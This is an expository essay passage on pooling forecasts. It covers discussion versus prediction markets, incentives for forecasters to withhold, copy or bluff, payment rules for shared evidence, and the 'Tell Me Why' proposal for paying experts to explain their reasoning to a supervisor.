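Few experiments have directly compared discussion with trading. In one, published in the *Journal of Prediction Markets*, 24 groups of four people forecast the results of a survey on the popularity of five mobile phone designs. Half the groups talked and then agreed on a forecast. In the other half, members took turns trading with an automated market maker. The markets' forecasts were more accurate and varied less.

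The two formats also awarded prizes differently, though. Talking groups competed against each other, so each had 11 rivals, while traders competed as individuals, perhaps against only the three others in their group. People with many rivals and few prizes have a reason to gamble on an unusual forecast, which might explain some of the variation among the talking groups. All the groups forecast the same survey, so the experiment is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

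Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong published a broader comparison in 2011, with 227 participants. Some met face to face and some traded in a prediction market. Others worked in nominal groups, where people write down their own estimates before discussing them, or used the Delphi method, where people revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback. Every group answered ten factual questions with percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the markets did worse than the face-to-face meetings on three questions and better on none.

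This result shows how much depends on the task more than it contradicts the phone experiment. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions that did not involve knowledge scattered among the members, so a meeting or a market had little private evidence to pool. Their trial therefore can't show which method is better at bringing out a hidden profile.

### Months of argument without agreement

Forecasters can also exchange reasons at length and barely change their forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in the risks. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams for each group, and then in mixed teams. The organizers offered rewards for explanations and persuasion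 as well as for good forecasts.

The specialists and superforecasters wrote millions of words over several months, but their views hardly converged. By the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. They disagreed most about artificial intelligence. The specialists put the chance of it causing extinction by then at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

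These forecasters knew each other's numbers and many of each other's reasons, so Aumann's theorem suggests that their priors differed. A superforecaster might start from how rarely species like ours die out, and a specialist from how a new technology might behave, and both could then find the same argument weak. Or they may not have trusted each other's judgement, in which case they would have learned little from a colleague's probability.

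Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, so the tournament doesn't show whether the debate should have moved people more. The camps stayed apart, so the debate didn't destroy the diversity that Estimize lost. But a client who wanted one number would still have had to choose between the camps or average them, much as they would have without the debate.

### How much of a colleague's opinion to show

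Estimize responded by hiding other people's forecasts until a user had made her own. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov 2026) studies the next step, when a forecaster is about to revise a submitted forecast. In the model, two experts, A and B, each see some evidence about a yes-or-no question and submit a forecast, then see more evidence and submit a final one. Between the first and final forecasts, a platform can show A's first forecast to B. The decision maker eventually sees everything, and once the outcome is known, each expert earns a wage that depends on how able her record makes her look.

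More able experts have better evidence, and they follow their new evidence when it contradicts the old. A less able expert sometimes repeats her first forecast instead, because sticking to a forecast that turns out to be right makes her look good. She is more tempted to do this if she learns that her colleague agreed with her first forecast, and if she repeats it, her new evidence never reaches the decision maker.

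Under the conditions that Lukyanov studies, the best rule is for the platform to show B some of the agreements and none of the disagreements, so hearing nothing suggests to B that A may have disagreed. In his benchmark case, A's and B's first forecasts agree 55% of the time, and under his formula the platform reveals about 71% of those agreements. If B hears nothing, the chance that A agreed with her is only about 26%, just low enough for a less able B to report her new evidence.

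The platform can't reveal every agreement, because B could then infer disagreement from silence and would always know A's forecast. It has to choose at random which agreements to reveal. With two colleagues, it can skip the random choice and send B a confirmation only when both agree with her. If she hears nothing, she knows that at least one disagreed, but not whether both did.

The gains are small. In the benchmark case, the selective rule produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing B everything, and over ten more than showing her nothing. The gains also depend on the experts giving honest first forecasts. In another equilibrium of the model, both experts ignore their evidence and the platform's rule makes no difference.

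The ranking can reverse when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that failing to prepare for a disaster is nine times as bad as preparing for one that never comes. The decision maker then prepares unless both experts have said "no" twice, so she needs to trust those answers. But the selective rule makes a less able B more likely to repeat an early "no" that A shared, even when B's new evidence points to "yes". In this case, showing B nothing leads to better decisions than the selective rule.

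## Why forecasters withhold evidence or free-ride: contests and strategic traders

A platform can choose how much of a colleague's forecast to show, but it can show evidence only if somebody has found and shared it. Suppose the port clerk suspects that the gangways will be late and could confirm it by phoning the manufacturer. If he is competing with other forecasters for a prize, he may withhold what he learns, because telling them would reduce his winnings or lower his rank. If he publishes it, people who know nothing about the terminal can copy his forecast and score as well as he does. If he expects them to copy him, he may not make the call.

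Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. An organizer who forces the clerk to publish stops him from withholding evidence, but also makes copying easier and the phone call less worthwhile.

### What it costs to tell a rival

Suppose an electrician and a rival compete for $100, which goes to whoever has the better Brier score on whether a ferry terminal opens on time. Both start at 50%. The electrician then learns that the power supply has passed its inspection and moves to 70%, while her rival stays at 50%. She wins if the terminal opens on time, so she has a 70% chance of winning and expects $70. If she tells her rival about the inspection and both report honestly, they tie at 70% and toss a coin for the prize, so she expects only $50. Sharing the evidence would therefore cost her $20 on average. If she stays silent, the organizer gets a worse average forecast, 60% instead of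 70%.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe how platforms of the time discouraged sharing by ranking people on their accuracy relative to each other. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, came with blank comments. On Metaculus, one of the ten top-ranked forecasters commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, and the other nine on between 0.7% and 21%. We don't know how often they would have commented without a ranking, and some were probably just busy. But one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that "it's better for me not to share".

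After participants posted few comments in the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organizers required at least three from each participant. They still had no way to know what evidence participants had left out of their comments.

Sharing can also benefit the forecaster who does it, because someone may point out a mistake in her reasoning before the question closes. Staying silent doesn't fully hide what she knows, since other people can see her probability. As Sempere and Lawsen point out, a forecast of 100% with a blank comment, from someone with a good record, suggests that she knows something. They also found that both sites had cooperative communities that frowned on gaining accuracy at others' expense. They doubted that this would last as prizes grew, since people who share will tend to fall in the rankings relative to those who don't.

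A forecaster can also publish false evidence. In July 2017, Delphi Analytica released an apparently fake poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the main motive was to fool the press. But anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and sold at 70 within hours.

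### Contests that reward honest reports

Winner-takes-all prizes distort forecasts, which makes it harder to infer forecasters' evidence from them. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

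In a simulation by Sempere and Lawsen, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each of five questions finished in the top three of 31 people 13.5% of the time. Misreporting on two of the questions could raise this to 17.3%. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, the chance that a given forecaster wins the prize is

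1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

where scores run from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. She can't change the others' scores by changing her own report, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her own expected score, which means reporting honestly.

In the ferry contest, the electrician's expected score is 0.79 and her rival's is 0.75, so her chance of winning is 52%. Telling him about the inspection now costs her $2 instead of $20. But the evidence is also worth only $2 to her, so she has little reason to look for it. If twelve people enter and the other eleven know nothing, the evidence is worth 33 cents to her. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one question, under mild conditions, no contest that keeps forecasters honest can favour the better one more strongly than this lottery does.

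With many questions, the organizer can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win. This rewards skill far better, but neither version gives forecasters a reason to explain their forecasts, and helping a rival still lowers the helper's chance of winning.

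A scoring formula can also reward dishonesty without any prize. Good Judgment Open averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks determine the whole score, but if it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who believes 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks.

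Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. It had also raised the matter during the IARPA tournament, where the other participants voted not to fix it. The flaw can reward forecasts that are too extreme, so it may explain some of the benefit the Good Judgment Project got from pushing its averages towards 0 or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

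### Copying the crowd

If a site shows the crowd's forecast, someone with no evidence can copy it. Suppose the site scores each person by how far her Brier score is below the average of the others', and adds up the results over all questions. Three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. A fourth person who enters their average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 and gains 0.06. Her gain is the same if the event doesn't happen, and it equals the diversity of the three forecasts as Da and Huang measure it.

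Sempere and Lawsen prove that under this rule, copying the average is never worse than leaving a question blank. Metaculus used a different formula but also rewarded people for answering many questions. One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a newcomer who submitted the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months.

Copied forecasts add no evidence, and they make the average slower to respond to news. If ten people say 50% and one of them finds evidence and moves to 90%, the average rises to 54%. If ten copiers also entered 50% and don't update, it rises only to 52%. Sempere and Lawsen are not very worried about beginners who start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it a little, because the adjustments may improve the average and the beginners get practice.

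Traders can copy a price in the same way. Bossaerts, in *Information aggregation in markets*, asks why anyone would rely on their own information if the market's estimate is better than any individual's. If nobody did, the price could not reveal anything. He credits the question to the economist Martin Hellwig and reports that recent experiments show the problem is real. Chen and Kwasnica's traders did something somewhat similar when they followed the price even in parity markets.

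### Who pays for the search

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that prices can't reflect all the evidence if it is costly to gather. If they did, a trader who paid for research would earn no more from trading than one who only looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research and there would be no evidence for prices to reflect. In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, which lets those traders earn enough to cover the cost of their research.

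An LMSR market deals with this by having the operator pay. The electrician expected to gain 8.2 from her trade, so she would spend up to that much to learn the inspection result. But a second electrician who buys the same result and trades after her earns nothing, so if each expects the other to trade first, neither may buy it.

Comments can reveal a forecaster's evidence faster than prices do. Suppose twelve forecasters work as a team and split its reward equally. One of them can spend $10 to find evidence that would add $60 to the reward. Her share of the $60 is $5, so she would lose $5, although the team would gain $50.

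In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere suggests paying a selected group in proportion to the accuracy of its joint forecasts. This works well against withholding, because a member who already has the evidence gains $5 by sharing it and loses nothing, but $5 is not enough to make her search for it. A team of five would give her more reason to search, since her share would be $12, but fewer people would be searching, and rival teams would still have a reason to keep secrets from each other. Paying each of the twelve members the full $60 would also make the search worthwhile, but the organizer would spend $720 on evidence worth $60, and some of that would go to people who did nothing.

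Money isn't the only motive. The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters a flat fee, and many of its team members still did research and shared it. A leaderboard or a sense of loyalty can make up for a shortfall of $5, though perhaps not one of $5,000.

Sempere and Lawsen also propose paying each forecaster a score based partly on her own accuracy and partly on the crowd's improvement on a starting forecast, so helping others raises her pay. This works only if the organizer pays the score directly. If the scores only determine how forecasters divide a fixed prize, helping a rival again reduces the helper's share. But without a fixed prize, the organizer can't set the budget in advance, which they admit makes the scheme unattractive to funders.

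### Waiting and bluffing in markets

A trader reveals evidence by trading on it, so she may prefer to wait, or to trade against it first. Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives an example that amounts to the matching-coins contract, with one fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. The contract opens at 50 cents, and the trader who sees the fair coin goes first.

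If the first trader is honest, she buys until the price reaches 51 cents after seeing heads, and sells until it reaches 49 cents after seeing tails. If she instead sells after seeing heads, the second trader concludes that she saw tails. If he also saw heads, he sells until the contract is nearly worthless, and she can then buy contracts for about a cent each that will pay $1. In an LMSR market with b = 100, the misleading trade costs her about $0.06 on average, and buying from 1 cent back up to 99 cents would earn her about $460.

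Her plan works only if her victim trusts her trades. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, studied LMSR markets in which everyone knows that the others may bluff. The result depends on how the traders' evidence is related. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, as in the ferry example, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. Evidence is also independent in this way when a batch of products is made from either good or poor materials and each buyer knows only whether her own item broke.

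If the pieces of evidence are independent, honest early trading is not an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a contract that pays if two coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob the other, and they trade in the order Alice, Bob, Alice. Chen and colleagues simplify the analysis by requiring Alice's first trade to be either honest or the trade she would make if she had seen heads.

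With fair coins, the contract is worth 25 cents at the start. If Alice has seen tails and is honest, she sells until the price is 0 and earns 28.8 (with b = 100). If she pretends to have seen heads, she pushes the price up to 50 cents, which loses her 40.5 because the contract is worthless. Half of the time, Bob has heads and raises the price to 75 cents, and she then earns 138.6 by selling until the price is 0. Her average profit from bluffing is therefore also 28.8. In equilibrium, she bluffs one time in three when she has tails, and Bob stops at 75 cents because he knows this. Her last trade corrects the price, but anyone who acted on the bluff before then would have been misled.

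Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extend these results to many kinds of evidence. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Two pieces of evidence are complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other, as with the temperature and the dew point, because rain is likely when the two are close.

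The electrician's and the clerk's evidence are substitutes. With b = 100, she expects to earn 8.2 if she trades before him and 6.9 if she trades after him. The evidence is complementary in the contract on whether two coins match, where each coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trader who has seen heads expects to earn 1.3 if she goes first and 51.1 if she goes second, because she then knows both coins. Chen and Waggoner prove that traders rush to reveal their evidence in every equilibrium if it consists of substitutes in a strong sense, and wait as long as they can if it consists of complements in a similarly strong sense. Both results assume that traders can read each other's evidence from the price, so complementary evidence can cause delay even when the price could reveal it.

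Operators have limited means to prevent this. Chen and Waggoner show that an operator can't in general choose a scoring rule that turns a given set of evidence into substitutes. Chen and colleagues propose a version of the LMSR that shrinks the payoffs of later trades, and prove that the price then approaches the pooled probability at an exponential rate, even if some traders bluff. However, this also reduces the earnings of traders who didn't withhold evidence but simply found it late.

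People who share information directly can still have a reason to wait. Chen and Waggoner discuss a model of question-and-answer forums in which each person can post one answer, and the prize goes to the answer that lifts the asker's total knowledge past a secret threshold. People post early if their answers are substitutes, but if the answers are complements, they would rather wait and post the one that crosses the threshold.

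### Paying for each contribution

An organizer could instead pay each person for how much her evidence improved the combined forecast. Conitzer compares several payment rules for settings where people report their evidence directly and the organizer works out the probability. Each person could receive the score of a forecast based on her evidence alone, or everyone could receive the score of the combined forecast. The organizer could also pay each person for the improvement at the moment she reports, or for her average improvement over all the orders in which people could have reported, which economists call the Shapley value. Under the pivotal rule, each person receives the score of the combined forecast minus the score it would have had without her evidence.

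Suppose that two people both report that the power supply has passed its inspection, and the terminal opens on time. Separately, suppose that two people report what they saw of two fair coins, and a contract depends on whether the coins match. Using log scores with b = 100 and counting the opening forecast of 50% as zero, the inspection is worth 33.6 in total and the two coins are worth 69.3. The payments are:

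| Payment rule | Two reports of the same inspection | One report on each coin |
|---|---|---|
| Own evidence alone | 33.6 each | 0 each |
| Combined forecast | 33.6 each | 69.3 each |
| Improvement, in order of reporting | 33.6, then 0 | 0, then 69.3 |
| Shapley value | 16.8 each | 34.7 each |
| Pivotal | 0 each | 69.3 each |

Total payments always equal the value of the evidence only under the Shapley value and payment in order of reporting. Payment in order makes timing matter, as in a market. The Shapley value treats both people alike, but someone who overhears the inspection result can report it as her own and take half of the payment. Under the pivotal rule, she would gain nothing by repeating it, but she would also eliminate the payment to the person who found it. Two people who each paid for the inspection result would both receive nothing. Conitzer proves that honest reporting is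 best under the pivotal rule even for people who know each other's evidence.

These figures assume that the evidence correctly pointed to the terminal opening on time. If the terminal had opened late, each gain of 33.6 would have been a loss of 51.1, so contributors must be willing to owe money for honest evidence that pointed the wrong way.

The rules also require the organizer to know in advance what every possible piece of evidence would imply. Conitzer admits that this is impractical when the evidence is something like a candidate's staff seeming motivated. He sketches a design in which information agents post facts in ordinary language and, after each post, probability agents trade until they reach a new price. The poster earns the change in the price's score. Nobody has to calculate what a fact is worth, but the poster's pay depends on traders understanding it, and she can trade on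 it or tip off a friend before she posts.

Some proposed markets pay for forecasts instead of evidence. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a buyer, such as a wind farm, posts its own forecast and the price it will pay for improvements. Sellers submit forecasts with stakes that show their confidence. The market pays them partly for their accuracy relative to each other and partly for improving the buyer's forecast. Sellers keep their data private, which appeals to companies that would never publish it, but the buyer doesn't learn why the forecast changed.

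Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, point out that paying sellers for what they contribute to a combined forecast is hard to reconcile with honest reporting and a balanced budget. They pay for accuracy instead, which secures both but doesn't measure what each seller adds. Suppose two sellers forecast 70% after reading the same announcement, and a third forecasts 65% based on a separate fact. Pooling the two pieces of evidence gives 81%. If the event happens, the third seller gets the worst score, although hers is the only forecast whose removal would change the pooled probability.

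The remaining option is to have people judge which comments helped. Sempere notes that some platforms let users upvote insightful forecasters, but if upvotes were worth money, forecasters would have less reason to give them to rivals. Metaculus has experimented with rewarding good reasoning directly, and he warns that reasoning can read well and still be wrong. Sempere and Lawsen planned to test a compromise in which judges pick the useful comments and the commenters' scores on that question are multiplied, so that a helpful-sounding comment earns little if its author forecasts badly.

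## Paying for explanations through a supervisor: the Tell Me Why proposal

Judges who pay for helpful comments may end up paying for good writing. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a judge who makes forecasts himself. Forecasters give this supervisor their probabilities and reasons, and each earns money according to how much more accurate his forecast becomes after he reads her submission, so nobody has to grade the reasons. The proposal is purely theoretical and starts with a model of why reasons help.

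### What a rationale adds to a number

In the ferry example, when two people both said 70%, the pooled probability was 70% if they had read the same announcement and 84% if they knew separate facts. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, a listener who hears only the numbers, and knows that about half of such people's evidence usually overlaps, would say 76%. If both people add a rationale, which explains the evidence behind their forecast, she can count any shared evidence once and get the right probability in either case.

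The model measures forecasts in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 1.69 at 84%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Each expert's evidence is a sum of separate facts, some of which other experts also have.

Two numbers describe the evidence, and all the experts know both. The first, τ, is how far one expert's evidence moves the log odds towards the truth on average. If τ is 0.85, a typical expert who starts at 50% moves to about 70% when the event is going to happen. Because the evidence is noisy, about a quarter of experts would move the wrong way. The second, ρ, is the share of their evidence that any two experts have in common.

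Without rationales, experts can infer the strength of each other's evidence from the forecasts but not its content. The best they can do is add everything up and shrink the total to allow for the average overlap. After t experts, the log odds have moved towards the truth by an average of

tτ / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

With rationales, everyone can see which facts are new and count each fact once. The log odds then move by an average of τF, where

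F = 1 + (1 − ρ)(1 − kᵗ⁻¹) / (1 − k), with k = (1 − ρ)ᵅ

The extra parameter, α, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly experts run out of new things to say. From the third expert on, each adds k times as much new evidence as the one before. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, k is 0.71, and the totals, in multiples of τ, are:

| Experts so far | New evidence from the latest | Total without rationales | Total with rationales |
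|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

If τ is 0.85 and the event is going to happen, the combined forecast of five experts typically moves from 50% to about 87% when they explain their reasoning and to about 80% when they don't. It is on the wrong side of 50% about 16% of the time with rationales and 20% of the time without them, compared with 26% for a single expert. So in this example, most of the gain comes from hearing more people's forecasts, and the rest comes from hearing their reasons.

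Rationales add nothing when ρ is 0, because no facts overlap and the experts can add up their evidence. They also add nothing when ρ is 1, because everyone has the same evidence and one forecast contains all of it. In between, their value depends heavily on α. If α is 1, groups in the example approach 2τ with or without rationales, and rationales only get them there sooner. If α is close to 0, everyone shares the same background facts and each expert also has some private ones. A hundred experts with rationales would then reach about 50τ. Without rationales, they couldn't separate the shared facts from the private ones and would stay just below 2τ.

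Without rationales, the formula averages the experts' log odds and multiplies the result by t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ), much as the Good Judgment Project made its averages more extreme. For a large crowd the multiplier is close to 1/ρ, so the project's multipliers of 2 for traders and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters would correspond to overlaps of about one half and three quarters. This comparison is rough, partly because the project averaged probabilities instead of log odds.

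Srinivasan and colleagues prove that rationales always help when ρ is between 0 and 1, but this result depends on which patterns of overlap their model allows. Suppose there are three facts, and each of three forecasters knows a different pair of them. Adding up their evidence counts every fact twice, so anyone who knows the pattern can halve the total and get the pooled probability without rationales. Srinivasan and colleagues exclude patterns like this one because they work only for small groups. Rationales are most useful when the overlap is uneven or unknown, as it was for Osipov and Osipov's scientists.

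The model may underestimate the value of rationales, because real forecasters don't know ρ. It may also overestimate their value, because it assumes that a rationale reveals all of an expert's evidence and that every reader understands it without effort.

### The payment rule

The experts submit one at a time, and each sees all the earlier submissions and the supervisor's forecast after each one. She submits a probability and can add a rationale, which takes effort c. The supervisor then updates his forecast. After the event, the organizer pays the expert by the LMSR formula, but with the supervisor's forecasts before and after her submission in place of the two market prices. The organizer chooses the constant a, which scales the payment as b does in a market. The supervisor earns the log score of each of his forecasts minus the log score of the starting forecast, so he does best by always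 reporting what he believes.

If the electrician submits "70%" with no explanation when the supervisor's forecast is 50%, he adopts her number, because he has no evidence of his own and believes she is honest. With a = 100, she expects to earn 8.2. If she had explained about the inspection, he would have adopted the same number and paid her the same amount, but she would have had to write the explanation. So she doesn't explain, and neither does anyone else. This hurts the later experts, who can't tell whether her evidence is the same as theirs, and the supervisor, whose later forecasts are worse.

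The supervisor therefore commits in advance to leaving his forecast unchanged whenever a submission has no rationale, so a bare forecast earns nothing. If writing an explanation takes effort worth 5, the electrician expects a net gain of 3.2 from doing so. She also has no reason to misstate her probability, because the supervisor adopts whatever number she gives and the log score pays her most, on average, for reporting her true belief.

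Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs fit everyone else's behaviour and nobody could expect to gain by acting differently at any stage.

### Would the supervisor ignore a useful forecast?

When a 70% forecast arrives without an explanation, keeping the promise is no longer in the supervisor's interest. He believes the number, so he could raise his expected score by 8.2 (on the same scale) by adopting it. If he ignores it, he gives up that amount in every round until somebody explains. Experts who expect him to give in won't bother to write explanations, so the scheme works only if something binds him to his promise.

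One solution is for the supervisor to handle many questions and protect his reputation for keeping his word. Another is to use a program that discards any submission without a rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a language model as supervisor, partly because it wouldn't need to be paid. The organizer could also let the supervisor use bare forecasts but refuse to pay for them. The experts would have the same reason to explain, and no information would be wasted.

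The promise has another weakness if somebody submits a forecast without an explanation. The next expert can see the electrician's 70%, while the official forecast is still 50%. If he believes her, he can submit 70% with some plausible reason of his own and collect the 8.2 that she gave up. This never happens in the equilibrium, where everyone explains, but on a real platform some people would forget to explain or not bother.

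Economists have studied similar promises in other settings. *A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) considers a group that chooses between two options after its members privately gather evidence. They gather too little because everyone benefits from the others' work. The group can do better by committing to reject its preferred option unless the evidence for it is overwhelming, even though it will sometimes reject an option that the evidence favours. Like the supervisor's promise, this rule is meant to change what people do beforehand, even though following it can look foolish afterwards.

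However, *Evidence games* (2017) finds that under natural conditions a decision maker who rewards people for the evidence they disclose gains nothing by committing to a reward policy in advance instead of choosing the reward afterwards. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* shows that a related result, that commitment has no value, depends on perfectly accurate evidence. In the supervisor's case, commitment matters even with accurate evidence, because writing an explanation takes effort and leaving one out is not a bad sign. An electrician who submits 70% without an explanation isn't hiding anything that should lower the supervisor's opinion of the estimate.

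### False, partial and empty reasons

The equilibrium gives experts a strict incentive to report their true probability, but not their true rationale, because any explanation that fits the number earns the same pay. The electrician could write that the terminal has finished hiring its staff, if that would also justify 70%. Suppose the next expert's only evidence is the same inspection she heard about. If she had cited the inspection, he would have recognized his own evidence and stayed at 70%. Because she cited the hiring instead, he counts the inspection again and submits 84%.

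Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert in proportion to the supervisor's later scores. An expert who gave a false rationale would then lose money, because it would make later forecasts worse. In the ferry example, the mistaken rise to 84% lowers the supervisor's expected score by 6.6, so an electrician with a 10% share would lose 0.66. That is enough to make an otherwise indifferent person tell the truth, but it would not deter someone who owned contracts on the terminal or wanted to keep her sources from a rival.

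The proposal also needs a standard for what counts as a rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues let the supervisor ignore explanations that don't fit the forecast, but "I have followed this project closely and things look good" fits a forecast of 70%. If the supervisor accepts it, he is back to accepting forecasts without reasons. If he rejects it, he is judging the quality of the reasons, which the payment rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

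There are other equilibria besides the honest one. If everybody expects stock phrases, experts will rely only on each other's numbers, and no one will gain by writing a careful explanation. The later-score bonus doesn't help, because an honest rationale improves later forecasts only if later experts believe it. In another equilibrium, the supervisor assumes that all submissions are worthless and never changes his forecast. Experts then earn nothing by writing, so they don't write, and he never finds out that he was wrong. An organizer could make these outcomes less likely by starting with experts known for careful explanations.

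### Small findings and pieces of a puzzle

The organizer has to set the payment scale, a, high enough to make explanations worth writing. Srinivasan and colleagues require that an expert's expected pay exceed c on average over everything she might have learned. But an expert usually knows what she has learned before she decides whether to write it up. If her evidence would move the supervisor only from 80% to 82%, she expects to earn 0.13 with a = 100, so she won't spend effort worth 5. To make the effort worthwhile, the organizer would have to raise a to about 3,900, and she would then gain 96 if the event happened and lose 411 if it didn't. Few people would take that risk for an expected 5. Many small findings would therefore go unreported, as would a careful search that turned up nothing.

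A fact can also leave the forecast unchanged until someone supplies another. In the matching-coins contract, the trader who sees heads still puts the chance of a match at 50%. Under the supervisor scheme, she would pay c to explain what she saw and earn nothing, because the forecast wouldn't move. Neither trader explains, so the forecast stays at 50%, as it would in a market. Discussion has its biggest advantage over a price in cases like this, and the basic scheme loses that advantage. The problem doesn't appear in the model, which assumes that evidence adds up. The bonus for later scores would help, since the trader would receive a share of the large improvement her coin makes possible.

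Hossain and colleagues, including Yiling Chen, who co-wrote *Tell Me Why*, raise a different objection. The scheme shuts out people who can't explain their reasons and people who have no new information, though they may draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. An experienced port pilot might feel sure that the terminal will be late, and be right more often than not, without being able to say why. He can bet on his hunch in an ordinary market or in the one that Hossain and colleagues propose.

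### Experts who choose their moment

In the model, each expert appears once, at a fixed point in the sequence. If experts could choose when to appear, some would wait, because the organizer has to raise a over time. Later experts have less to add, but their explanations take just as much work to write. If a were five times higher for the fifth expert than for the first, an electrician who was confident that nobody else knew about the inspection could earn several times as much by reporting it later. An expert who worried that someone else would mention the inspection would have a reason to report early.

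An expert who could submit twice might mislead the supervisor and later correct him, as in the bluffing that Chen and colleagues studied in prediction markets. With a constant a, she would gain only if another expert acted on the false information before she corrected it. Bluffing would also be riskier here than in a market. To move the supervisor, she would have to write down a false reason that everyone could check later, whereas a misleading trade can pass for an honest mistake.

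### Variations on the design

An organizer with time to read everything can do without a separate supervisor if he commits to ignoring forecasts that come without explanations and to reporting his honest opinion of the rest.

Srinivasan and colleagues also recast the scheme as a market in which the supervisor trades on each expert's behalf with the organizer's automated market maker. They suggest letting experts hand over money along with their reasons. Each expert would decide how much to risk, so cautious experts could limit their losses. The supervisor would decide what to buy, and would buy nothing without a rationale, so the pilot still couldn't bet on his hunch.

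For large crowds, Tell Me Why proposes a tree in which small groups report to local supervisors, who each pass a combined forecast and rationale up to the next level. The rule against bare forecasts applies at every level, so local supervisors have to summarize their groups' evidence. The summaries would need to be specific. If two of them mention only "good news from the site", the supervisor above can't tell whether both groups heard about the same inspection, and the overlap problem returns one level up.

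Another version drops the need for an observed outcome and pays experts according to the organizer's own final forecast.

A language model could serve as supervisor in any of these versions, and it could keep a running summary of the facts so that each new expert doesn't have to read everything. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a working system with a language-model supervisor. Several language-model agents search for information and forecast independently. The supervisor then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. The system has no payments, and the agents don't read each other's reasoning before they forecast, so it illustrates the supervisor's reading job but not the incentives.

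It also matters whether a supervisor can tell a good rationale from a bad one. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found that human ratings of the Good Judgment Project's rationales correlated only weakly with how much the forecast beat the recent crowd (0.07), and much more strongly with the square root of the word count (0.62), although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. On the same rationales, a language model's composite score for 60 reasoning patterns correlated better with how much the forecast beat the crowd (0.23). In a separate set of forecasts, human ratings did about as well as the model's scores for single forecasts. The model's scores were also better at identifying weak forecasters than at picking out the best ones. A supervisor could use them to be wary of poor reasoning, but they would be an unreliable basis for deciding between two strong experts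 who disagree.

### Paying people to explain, in the laboratory

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiment but call one a natural next step. The closest existing test is in *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024). Participants answered 15 questions about personal finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more than passive ones after fees, and then recorded their reasoning for a stranger. As in the supervisor scheme, their pay depended on someone else's accuracy, since they were more likely to get a bonus if the stranger then answered correctly.

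The listeners gave their own answers, then learned the speaker's answer, either alone or with the recording, and could change their minds. Seeing only the answer raised the share of correct responses from 55.4% to 59.5%, and hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. In a further experiment, telling listeners how confident the speaker was did not significantly change how often they adopted the speaker's answer, so the explanations conveyed something that a confidence number did not. Among listeners who started out wrong and were paired with a correct speaker, written transcripts had about 62% of the recordings' effect.

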